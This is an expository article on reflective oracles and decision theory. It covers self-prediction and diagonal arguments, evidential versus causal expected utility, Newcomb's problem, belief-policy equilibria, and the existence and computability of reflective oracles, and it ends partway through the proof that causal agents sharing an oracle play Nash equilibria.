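# Reflective oracles and evidential decision theory: equilibria between an agent's beliefs and its policy

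## Why is it hard for an agent to predict its own choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. Textbooks usually place the agent outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees the game respond but never needs a model of their own behavior. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this player with an agent that is part of its own environment. The embedded agent's upcoming choice is a fact about the world, so a full account of the world has to include it.

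Even ordinary problems call for an agent to predict its own choices. An agent that plans several steps ahead needs to know what it will do at the later steps. An agent that faces a copy of itself, or an opponent who has read its source code, learns a great deal about the other side by predicting its own choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore gives its model agent probabilities for its own future actions as well as for everything else.

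It is hard for an agent to predict its own choice because the choice depends on the agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about that choice. A forecast can lead the agent to avoid the predicted action, making the forecast false, or to take it. Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes how the forecast can lead the agent to take the action. An agent that is already sure it will do X may reason that if it did Y, something terrible would follow. This is logically allowed because "if Y, then disaster" counts as true whenever Y is false. So the agent does X, as it expected.

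Reflective oracles are a mathematical device for making an agent's beliefs about its choice agree with the choice it makes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced them in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) for agents that follow causal decision theory, one of the two main rules of choice. Later work took up the other, evidential decision theory, and research continues. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, the possibly random rule by which it chooses its actions.

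### A program that does the opposite

Suppose there is a deterministic program F that reads the code of any program, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether that program will output 0 or 1. We can then write a program D as follows.

1. Run F on D's own code and call the answer b.
2. Output 1 − b.

D outputs 1 if F predicts 0, and 0 if F predicts 1. F is wrong about D in both cases, so there is no perfect predictor. D needs access to its own code, and Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such programs exist. Logicians call this pattern of proof a diagonal argument.

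F cannot avoid this problem by running D, because D runs F, F would run D again, and neither would finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will stop, would not solve the problem either. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine that consults such an oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that consult it.

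Philosophers discuss a more physical version of this argument, which goes back to papers by Karl Popper and Michael Scriven. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given the prediction "red". A predictor can be right about what the box will do, but only if it doesn't give the box its prediction. Otherwise it will be wrong, however much it knows about the past and however long it computes. An agent cannot withhold its prediction from its own choice, because the prediction is one of the beliefs it bases the choice on.

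Ismael also describes the opposite case, in which every answer is correct. If an oracle is asked what answer it is about to give, any answer it gives is correct. Likewise, if a program outputs whatever F announces, 0 and 1 are both correct predictions. Questions about oneself can therefore have no correct answer or several, and a device that guarantees at least one correct answer may still allow more than one.

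Forecasting with probabilities partly solves the problem of the missing answer. Social scientists worked out the main idea in 1954, while asking whether a published forecast can be right even though publishing it changes how people behave. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes the solution that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave for market prices and Herbert Simon gave for election polls. Let x be the forecast and R(x) the result once people have heard it. A correct forecast is a number x* with R(x*) = x*, called a fixed point of R. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists if R is continuous and maps a closed, bounded interval into itself. Palacio-Vera objects that, to find x*, the forecaster would have to know R exactly, including how far people believe forecasts.

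To apply this to D, suppose the predictor gives D a probability p that D will output 1, and D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. The forecast p = 1/2 is correct. But suppose D instead outputs 1 if p is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Then no forecast is correct, because the true probability is 1 for any p up to 1/2 and 0 for any p above it. Brouwer's theorem does not apply here because D's response jumps at p = 1/2. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it never reveals p exactly and may answer at random at the jump.

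### Two ways to value an action

How an agent uses its forecast depends on its decision rule. Under both of the main rules, the agent maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The rules differ over which probabilities to use. Write s for a state of the world that the action a cannot affect, such as the contents of a sealed box, and u(s, a) for the utility of the outcome. When state and action together fix the outcome, the formulas that Everitt and colleagues give come down to these, with each sum running over all states s:

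- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the action a with the highest Σ P(s | a) · u(s, a).
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the action a with the highest Σ P(s) · u(s, a).

Here P(s | a) is the conditional probability of s given a. The standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is P(s and a) divided by P(a), provided P(a) is not zero. An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the state. A causal agent considers what would happen if something outside it imposed the action without changing the action's causes, so its beliefs about the state don't change.

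The usual case for telling the two apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it foresaw that the agent would take both. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sets the agent's confidence in the prediction at 95 percent. With utility equal to money, the evidential sums are:

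- one box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

The evidential agent takes one box. For the causal agent, let q be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever q is.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. People who take one box nearly always leave rich, which looks like a good reason to do the same. But Schwarz imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 percent of philosophers favoured two boxes, 21.3 percent favoured one, and the rest, nearly half, took neither side.

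An agent's prediction of its own choice affects q. A causal agent that knows it will take both boxes, and believes the predictor is 95 percent accurate, should set q to 0.05. It then expects 51,000 from taking both boxes and thinks taking one would bring 50,000. Basing q on its own predicted choice causes no problem here, because the agent takes both boxes for every value of q. It does cause a problem in Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more confident he should be that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. If he then decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

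An evidential agent runs into this circularity when it divides by P(a), its probability of taking action a. If the agent is sure that it will not do a, then P(a) is zero and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability it needs is 0/0. This causes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can predict itself may take a 5 dollar bill over a 10 dollar bill. Everitt and colleagues avoid the undefined probability by requiring the agent's model to give every action a probability above zero. The policy they study is deterministic, so they accept that the model doesn't match reality.

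The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent has no degrees of belief about what it will do, and that theories which assign them are mistaken. James Joyce, another philosopher, replied that a deliberating agent can reasonably assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. Levi's position would remove the circularity between an agent's beliefs and its choice. But an agent with no beliefs about its own choice also loses its best evidence about what its copies and predictors will choose.

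### How game theory handles a similar circle

In a game, each player's best move depends on what the other will do. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but the first foresees that too and switches to tails. No pair of choices is stable, because one player would always gain by switching.

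The usual remedy is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If both players choose heads with probability 1/2, each wins half the time and can't change that by switching strategy, even if they know the other's strategy exactly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, and his proof again uses a fixed-point theorem.

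An equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a causal agent defects. For the same reason, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 2. An evidential agent might cooperate if the other player thinks much as it does. Suppose it gives probability r to the two of them choosing alike, whichever action it takes. Cooperating is then worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r, so the agent cooperates when r is above 3/4. At 80 percent, the figure Schwarz uses for a similar partner in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*,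 cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

Mixed strategies remove the contradiction in Matching Pennies, but Fallenstein and colleagues are bothered that game theorists have to start from an explicit list of players and treat them as special objects, while real players are physical things like rocks or clouds. A Nash equilibrium is also only a consistent set of strategies. It doesn't explain how a program inside the world could work out its own strategy while the other programs are working out theirs.

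### Belief-policy equilibrium

The idea of an equilibrium also fits a single agent, with its beliefs about itself on one side and its policy on the other. A belief-policy equilibrium is a pair of beliefs and policy that meets two conditions:

- The beliefs predict the policy correctly. They give each action the probability with which the policy takes it.
- The policy is what the decision rule picks given those beliefs. Every action that the policy takes with positive probability has the highest expected utility, by that rule, when the agent computes it from those beliefs.

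Such a pair of beliefs and policy is a fixed point. Applying the rule to the beliefs gives a policy, and the correct beliefs about that policy are the original beliefs. Taylor describes this in *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, writing that ordinary EDT with a reflective oracle "seeks any equilibrium between beliefs and policy". Requiring only that the pair be an equilibrium is a weak demand, as a small example shows.

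The example comes from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, who study agents in surroundings that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. An agent picks a or b. A partner also picks a or b, by a separate random draw from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing if they differ. Let p be the probability that the agent's beliefs give to a, for itself and so for the partner. For a causal agent, a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, and there are three equilibria:

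| Probability of a | Value of a | Value of b | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent's belief is wrong at any other p. At p = 1/2, for instance, a is worth 1 and b is worth 1/2, so the agent is certain to pick a, which contradicts its belief. But an agent that expects to pick b has good reason to pick b, and gets half of what it could have had, even though its beliefs are accurate and its choice is the best one given those beliefs.

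Death in Damascus has only one equilibrium for a causal agent, which is to choose each city with equal probability. Bell and colleagues observe that Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium whenever outcomes depend continuously on the policy. The theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that can have several equally good answers. It does not establish how many equilibria there are or how good they are.

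An evidential agent that knows p exactly gets the same values for a and b when p is strictly between 0 and 1, because its own draw gives it no further information about the partner's. At p = 0 or p = 1, it would have to divide by zero to value the action it never takes. Whether such a pair counts as an equilibrium depends on what number, if any, the agent uses in place of 0/0.

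## How does a reflective oracle answer questions about itself?

A reflective oracle can be right about every program at once, including programs that use the oracle. It answers only questions about whether a probability is above a threshold, and it has some freedom in how it answers them.

### The definition

The programs are probabilistic oracle machines, which are ordinary computer programs with two extra instructions. They can flip a coin that has any rational probability of heads, and they can send a query to an oracle and continue according to the answer. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Roughly, the answer 1 means that M outputs 1 with probability above p, and the answer 0 means that it does not.

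An oracle O is a table that lists, for every query (M, p), the probability O(M, p) of answering 1. Repeated calls are independent, so a machine that sends the same query twice may get 1 and then 0.

Given a table, every machine has a definite probability of outputting 1 and a definite probability of outputting 0 when it runs with that table. O is reflective if it meets these conditions for every M and p:

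- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O answers 1 for certain.
- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, O answers 0 for certain.
- In all other cases, O may answer 1 with any probability.

If a machine M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, outputting 0 with probability above 1 − p is the same as outputting 1 with probability below p. O's answer is then unconstrained only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

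All the rows of this table have to be chosen together, because M's output may depend on O's answers, which in turn have to match M's output. The whole table must be correct about the machines that use it.

### Machines that do the opposite

The contrary program D is now a machine that sends O the query (D, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that O answers 1, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, O would have to answer 1 for certain, and D would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, O would have to answer 0 for certain, and D would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore has to answer this query with a fair coin flip, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

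The coin need not be fair at other thresholds. Suppose D sends the query (D, 0.3) instead and again outputs the opposite of O's answer. By the same reasoning, D must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so O must answer 1 with probability 0.7. O can usually answer "above 0.3" even though the probability is exactly 0.3, because the conditions do not restrict its answer at the threshold itself.

Because calls are independent, the number of times a machine sends a query matters. Suppose D sends (D, 0.3) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)², which must again equal 0.3, so x is 1 − √0.3, or about 0.45. If the second call repeated the first answer, x would still be 0.7. Independence is also essential for games. In Matching Pennies, a player who could send the opponent's query and receive the same random answer would know the opponent's move and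 win every round. Independent calls let the player learn only the probability of each move.

Other machines can still narrow down the probability that D outputs 1. With D at threshold 0.3, the query (D, 0.29) is certain to return 1 and (D, 0.31) is certain to return 0. A machine can make this interval as small as it likes, but it can't establish that the probability is exactly 0.3. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, identify this limit as the reason the diagonal argument fails against a reflective oracle.

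### Machines that may never stop

A program may also run forever. For example, a machine might output 1 with probability 1/4, output 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise never stop. O must answer 1 for thresholds below 1/4 and 0 for thresholds above 3/4, but it may answer freely in between. It could answer as if the machine always stopped and output 1 with probability 0.6, for instance, or with probability 0.3. The way an oracle assigns the leftover probability is called its completion of the machine.

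Definitions differ over how O may behave in the gap. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it, and call such an oracle a step reflective oracle. The cutoff is then the completed probability. Leike and colleagues let O randomize anywhere in the gap. To find a completed probability, they run a binary search for the point where the answers switch from 1 to 0. The search can end in a different place each time, so they take the average. If O flips a fair coin at every threshold from 1/4 to 3/4, the average is 1/2 by symmetry.

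Sam Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, gives a procedure that turns any machine M into one that stops with probability 1 and follows the completion:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Query O about M, with the midpoint of the interval as the threshold, and flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, output O's answer and stop.
4. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0, then return to step 2.

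The procedure never runs M and needs two queries on average. If the cutoff is 0.3, the successive answers are the binary digits of 0.3, which are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The procedure outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3.

No ordinary program can list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that always return a number. If one could, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from every function on the list. Eisenstat proves that an oracle machine can list every oracle-computable function from whole numbers to probabilities. If fₙ now denotes the nth function on this list, then g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n) is also on the list, say at position i. So fᵢ(i) = 1 − fᵢ(i), which gives fᵢ(i) = 1/2 rather than a contradiction.

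According to Jessica Taylor's *Forum Digest* (2015), early versions of the oracle returned 0 for any program that did not halt with every possible oracle. This let the oracle test whether an ordinary program halts, since one could write a machine that runs the program and then outputs 1, and query that machine at threshold 0. Benja Fallenstein replaced the rule in *Multibit reflective oracles*, where the oracle treats every machine as if it produced bits forever. This made it much easier to define a predictor that considers all programs, because one no longer had to exclude those that get stuck. Fallenstein then found, in *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, that questions about one bit at a time also suffice for long outputs, if each question includes the bits so far.

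### Why such an oracle exists

None of this shows that one table can be right about all machines together. The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues is easiest to follow if we first forget every machine except D at threshold 0.3. A candidate oracle is then a single number x, the probability of answering 1. Since D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, we can work out what the answer should have been:

| Candidate x | D's probability of outputting 1 | Corrected x |
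|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Above 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.7 | Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 | 0 |

A reflective oracle is a candidate that appears among its own corrections. In this example, 0.7 is the only such candidate. On a graph, the corrections run along the top as far as 0.7, drop straight down, and continue along the bottom. The diagonal, where the correction equals the candidate, crosses the vertical part. If the oracle could not randomize, the vertical part would be missing and there would be no crossing.

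The full proof does the same for all machines and all thresholds.

A candidate assigns each query (M, p) a probability a(M, p) that O answers 1. It also assigns each machine M a number v(M) from 0 to 1, which will turn out to be M's completed probability of outputting 1. A program together with its current memory contents counts as a machine, so the result of running M for one step is also a machine with its own v.

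**The correction map.** Each candidate has a set of corrections. In a correction, the new a(M, p) is 1 if v(M) is above p, 0 if v(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The new v(M) depends on M's next step:

- If M stops with output 1 or 0, the new v(M) is that output.
- If M makes an ordinary computing step and becomes N, the new v(M) is v(N).
- If M flips a coin, the new v(M) is the average of v over the two machines it may become, weighted by their probabilities.
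- If M sends a query, the new v(M) is again a weighted average, with the candidate's own a supplying the probability of the answer 1.

**Why a fixed point is reflective.** Suppose a candidate is one of its own corrections. Induction on T shows that, for every number of steps T, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. So if M outputs 1 with probability above p, then v(M) is above p and O answers 1. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, then v(M) is below p and O answers 0. For a machine that loops forever without flipping coins or sending queries, the equations require only that v stay the same from step to step. They don't determine its value, which is why completion is arbitrary.

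**Why a fixed point exists.** Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. In a locally convex topological vector space, a class that includes the infinite lists of real numbers needed here, the theorem guarantees a fixed point under these conditions:

- The set of candidates is non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that any mixture of two candidates is a candidate. Compact means here that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence in which each number converges.
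- Each candidate's set of corrections is non-empty, convex and closed, which means that it includes its own limits.
- The map has a closed graph. If a sequence of candidates converges to c, and corrections of those candidates converge to d, then d is a correction of c.

The candidates form a cube with infinitely many dimensions. The cube is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, a standard result in topology. Each number in a correction is either fixed or can take any value from 0 to 1, so the sets of corrections meet their condition.

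The closed graph condition takes the most care to check. The rules for v only take weighted averages, so they still hold in the limit. For a, suppose v(M) approaches p from above along a sequence of candidates. The corrected answer is 1 for every candidate in the sequence, so 1 must be acceptable in the limit, where v(M) equals p. An approach from below shows that 0 must be acceptable too, and convexity then requires every probability in between. The theorem therefore applies only because the oracle may randomize at the threshold.

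A commenter on *Multibit reflective oracles* pointed out that checking sequences is enough only if the space has a suitable notion of distance. It does, because there are countably many queries and machines. Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their version of the proof.

### Why there are many reflective oracles

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point and does not limit their number. Let R be a machine that sends the query (R, 1/2) and outputs whatever answer it gets. If O answers 1 with probability x, R outputs 1 with probability x. Three values of x are consistent:

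| O answers 1 with probability | R outputs 1 with probability | The conditions at threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Require the answer 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Require the answer 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Leave the answer open |

Any other value fails. At x = 0.8, for example, R would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so O would have to answer 1 for certain. If R uses a different threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the possible values are 0, p and 1.

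Each of these answers is part of some complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find answers to all the others that meet the reflection conditions. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that if a group of machines query the oracle only about each other, any answers that are consistent within the group extend to an oracle that is reflective everywhere. They compare this to extending a set of independent vectors to a basis. We can write infinitely many variants of R, each with slightly different code and each querying only about itself. We can choose any of the three answers for each variant independently, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles.

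There is no fact about R's output until we choose an oracle, and any of the three choices makes its own answer correct. An oracle therefore differs from a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't affect the weather. The agent whose partner draws from the same policy was in the same position as the oracle.

Because there is more than one reflective oracle, it also matters that everyone uses the same one. Someone who consults one reflective oracle about a copy of R that runs with another reflective oracle may get a wrong prediction. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical, but find it hard to see what could justify it for players in general. They think it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.

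### What can a computer work out?

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, we could write a deterministic program E that computes O(E, 1/2) to within 1/3, outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and outputs 1 otherwise. E flips no coins and sends no queries, so it outputs 1 either always or never, and O(E, 1/2) must be exactly 1 or 0. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell these apart, so E outputs the opposite of O's answer, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective. D does not lead to this contradiction because it receives only a random answer, while E would compute the probability of that answer.

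Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. This means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each O(M, p) that converges to the true value. We can stop the program at any time and read off its latest guess, but in general we cannot tell how close that guess is. The program searches for the oracle as follows:

1. List all queries in some order.
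2. At stage k, consider tables that give each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Test a table by running the machines in those queries for k steps, with this table as their oracle, and adding up the probabilities of the outputs. Runs that have not finished count towards neither output. Reject the table if it breaks a reflection condition.
4. If the table passes, look for a table at stage k + 1 that also passes and differs from it by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ on the old queries. If there is none, go back and try another table.

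The test allows for rounding error, so rounding off a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. The search can therefore always continue. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program revises its choice of table at each stage only finitely often and eventually settles on one sequence of tables. The limit of this sequence is a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist, but it relies on the earlier existence theorem to show that the search never runs out of tables.

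Leike and colleagues use limit-computability to show that no machine can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle, even though a reflective oracle is always right about programs that stop. Suppose some machine could. It would then have to work with the limit-computable oracle O. A halting test can settle whether O's endless guesses will ever again move by more than a given amount, so a machine could use it to compute O's values to a known accuracy. That machine could then do what E does, working out O's answer about itself and outputting the opposite, which is impossible.

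The result concerns methods that work with every reflective oracle, but particular oracles can contain much more information. Suppose the machines L₁, L₂, L₃, … all loop forever. Their missing outputs can be filled in arbitrarily, so some reflective oracle treats Lₙ as certain to output 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Asking that oracle about Lₙ at threshold 1/2 then decides whether the nth program halts. By the argument just given, such an oracle cannot be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues use the same freedom to show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

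The consistent guessing problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named, helps to place reflective oracles between computable functions and halting tests. We receive a program that outputs true, outputs false or never stops, and we must answer true or false. Our answer must match the program's output if there is one, and can be either if there is none. A reflective oracle solves this problem when we query it about the program at threshold 1/2, with 1 standing for true. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that the problem is strictly easier than deciding halting, though no ordinary program can solve it. A commenter there adds, without giving a proof, that some reflective oracle is "low", a term from computability theory meaning that deciding which machines halt when they use the oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

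Wyeth and colleagues also extend the limit-computable construction to machines with more than two possible outputs, which agents with three or more actions need. Their definition requires the cutoffs for all the outputs to add up to exactly 1. If the oracle were instead asked about each output separately, a machine that never stops could get a completed probability of 1 for each of three actions, for a total of 3. They prove that a limit-computable oracle also exists under this definition. Every distribution that an ordinary program can approximate to any chosen accuracy is computable with every reflective oracle, but they leave open whether any other distributions are.

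An ordinary computer can find exact answers if there are few enough questions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n queries whose machines send only queries from the same set, and at most B of them in a run. They turn the set into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Each query has a main player who chooses 0 or 1. For a query about machine M with threshold p, choosing 0 gives a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The player therefore prefers 1 exactly when a reflective oracle has to answer 1. The other players supply independent copies of the answers for machines that make several calls, and a variant of Matching Pennies ensures that each copy has the same probability of being 1 as the original. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game yields suitable answers. For D at threshold 0.3, the game has three players, and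 the main player chooses 1 with probability 0.7.

The forum post *Resource limited reflective oracles* looks for a computable oracle by limiting how long machines may run. Requiring correct answers only about machines that finish within some polynomial of n steps, where n is a number in the query, fails because a machine can raise its own limit. Given n, the machine simulates a long computation for n steps and, if that is too few, queries the oracle about itself with 2ⁿ in place of n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes little time, so each run in the chain stays within its own limit. Repeating this step would require the oracle to be right about computations of any length.

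The post solves this by not letting n grow from one query to the next. Queries in a chain then have bounded length, so there are finitely many of them, and a computer can search for consistent answers. If a machine exceeds its limit, the oracle may give any answer.

Such an oracle would still be powerful. It could carry out any computation that fits in a given amount of memory, however long it takes, because each machine could do a few steps and pass the intermediate state to the next machine in its query. It could also tell whether a puzzle has a solution, if solutions are easy to check, by answering a single query about whether a random guess succeeds with probability above a threshold smaller than the chance of picking any particular guess.

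These results are tentative. The author worked them out in about two hours and calls them "super-preliminary". A commenter found the argument about memory unclear and the existence proof not yet rigorous. Fallenstein and colleagues' finite games cover a closely related case, which is good reason to expect the existence proof can be completed.

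## Why do causal agents with a shared oracle play Nash equilibria?

Fallenstein and colleagues describe a causal agent whose whole program is one query to a reflective oracle. When several of these agents share an oracle and play a game with each other, the oracle's answers about them can be correct only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The shared oracle avoids a difficulty that economist Ken Binmore described in 1987. A program can predict an opponent by running the opponent's code, but it cannot both predict the opponent perfectly and play the game itself. Binmore wrote that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

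### One query compares two actions

The agent A models the world as an oracle machine W. W simulates everything in the world, including A's own program and any other agents, and returns a description of the outcome. If A is unsure about the laws of physics or the starting state, W first picks a hypothesis at random, using A's probabilities, and then simulates it.

A also has a machine W_A that takes an action a as input and simulates the same world with a in place of A's output. Suppose A controls a robot inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. W_A(a) then overwrites the signal from the robot's decision-making component, while everything else follows the rules. If a is the action A actually takes, W_A(a) must give the same result as W.

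In a simple example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. The utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so let them be 0.8 and 0.6. In general A cannot compare its actions by running W_A(0) and W_A(1) many times and averaging the utilities, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating A in the same way. Instead, A asks the oracle about a comparison machine E, which works as follows:

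1. Flip a fair coin.
2. On heads, run W_A(1) and find the utility u of the outcome. Output 1 with probability u, and 0 otherwise.
3. On tails, run W_A(0) and find the utility u of the outcome. Output 0 with probability u, and 1 otherwise.

Write U₁ and U₀ for the expected utilities of the two actions. The probability that E outputs 1 is

½ · U₁ + ½ · (1 − U₀) = ½ + ½ · (U₁ − U₀).

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 does. So A sends the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action given by the oracle's answer. In the example, E outputs 1 with probability ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.4, which is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 and A earns $20. The machine in the paper runs both simulations and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which gives the same total probability.

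If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer. A reflective oracle therefore always leads A to an action with the highest expected utility. Conversely, if A takes only such actions, the oracle's answer to (E, 1/2) meets the reflection conditions.

The oracle gives an answer even when U₁ and U₀ are equal. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if A instead estimated the two values more and more accurately until one was clearly higher, it could go on estimating forever when they are tied, because no estimate would ever separate them.

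An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare action 2 with the better of those, and so on.

Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, had already sketched this agent in the language of mathematical logic. That version of the oracle received two sentences, "a is strictly better than a′" and "a′ is strictly better than a", and could answer at random if neither was true. Paul Christiano commented that a version with oracle machines would be easier for computer scientists to follow. He and Taylor had worked one out in April 2013, after he discussed the idea with Scott Aaronson.

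### Matching pennies

A second agent needs no special treatment. Its program is one more part of the world that W simulates, and W can safely run the program because it sends only one query and then stops. This fits the view of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other people's acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015).

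In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 tails, and let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0. The first player wins if the coins match. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the first player's query, (E₁, 1/2), and y the probability that it answers 1 to the second player's query, (E₂, 1/2). Then x and y are also the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads.

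| | Value of heads | Value of tails | Probability that the comparison machine outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | y | 1 − y | y |
| Second player | 1 − x | x | 1 − x |

Suppose y is above 1/2. Then E₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 to the first player, and x = 1. But then E₂ never outputs 1, so the oracle must answer 0 to the second player, and y = 0, which contradicts the assumption. If y is below 1/2, the same steps give x = 0 and then y = 1, another contradiction. So y must be 1/2. The second player can choose randomly only if E₂ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so x must be 1/2 too.

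Each player therefore chooses heads half the time, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains an instruction to randomize.

The probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the first player gets only 0.5 for matching on tails, and nothing else changes. The first player is indifferent when y = 0.5(1 − y), so the second player's probability of heads, y, must now be 1/3, while x stays at 1/2.

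This answers an old puzzle about mixed strategies by explaining why the second player chooses heads exactly one time in three in equilibrium, despite being indifferent between heads and tails. Game theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes a player who really randomizes or only the opponents' uncertainty about what the player will do. Here the choice really is random, but the player has no reason of its own to prefer a particular probability. The probability of heads is 1/3 because any other value would make at least one of the oracle's answers wrong.

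The oracle can also produce mixtures of three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, it can answer the comparison of rock and paper with a fair coin flip, then favor scissors over the winner with probability 1/3. The agent then plays each action with probability 1/3.

### The theorem in both directions

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result for any finite number of players with two actions each. Let F be a machine that takes one action from every player and returns the outcome. Player i has a comparison machine Eᵢ, which runs F with player i's action set to 1 or 0 and gets the other actions by running the other players' programs. Player i's payoff from a combination of actions is their expected utility from the outcome F returns. Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1.

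**Theorem.** The strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflection conditions for the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

The proof has three steps:

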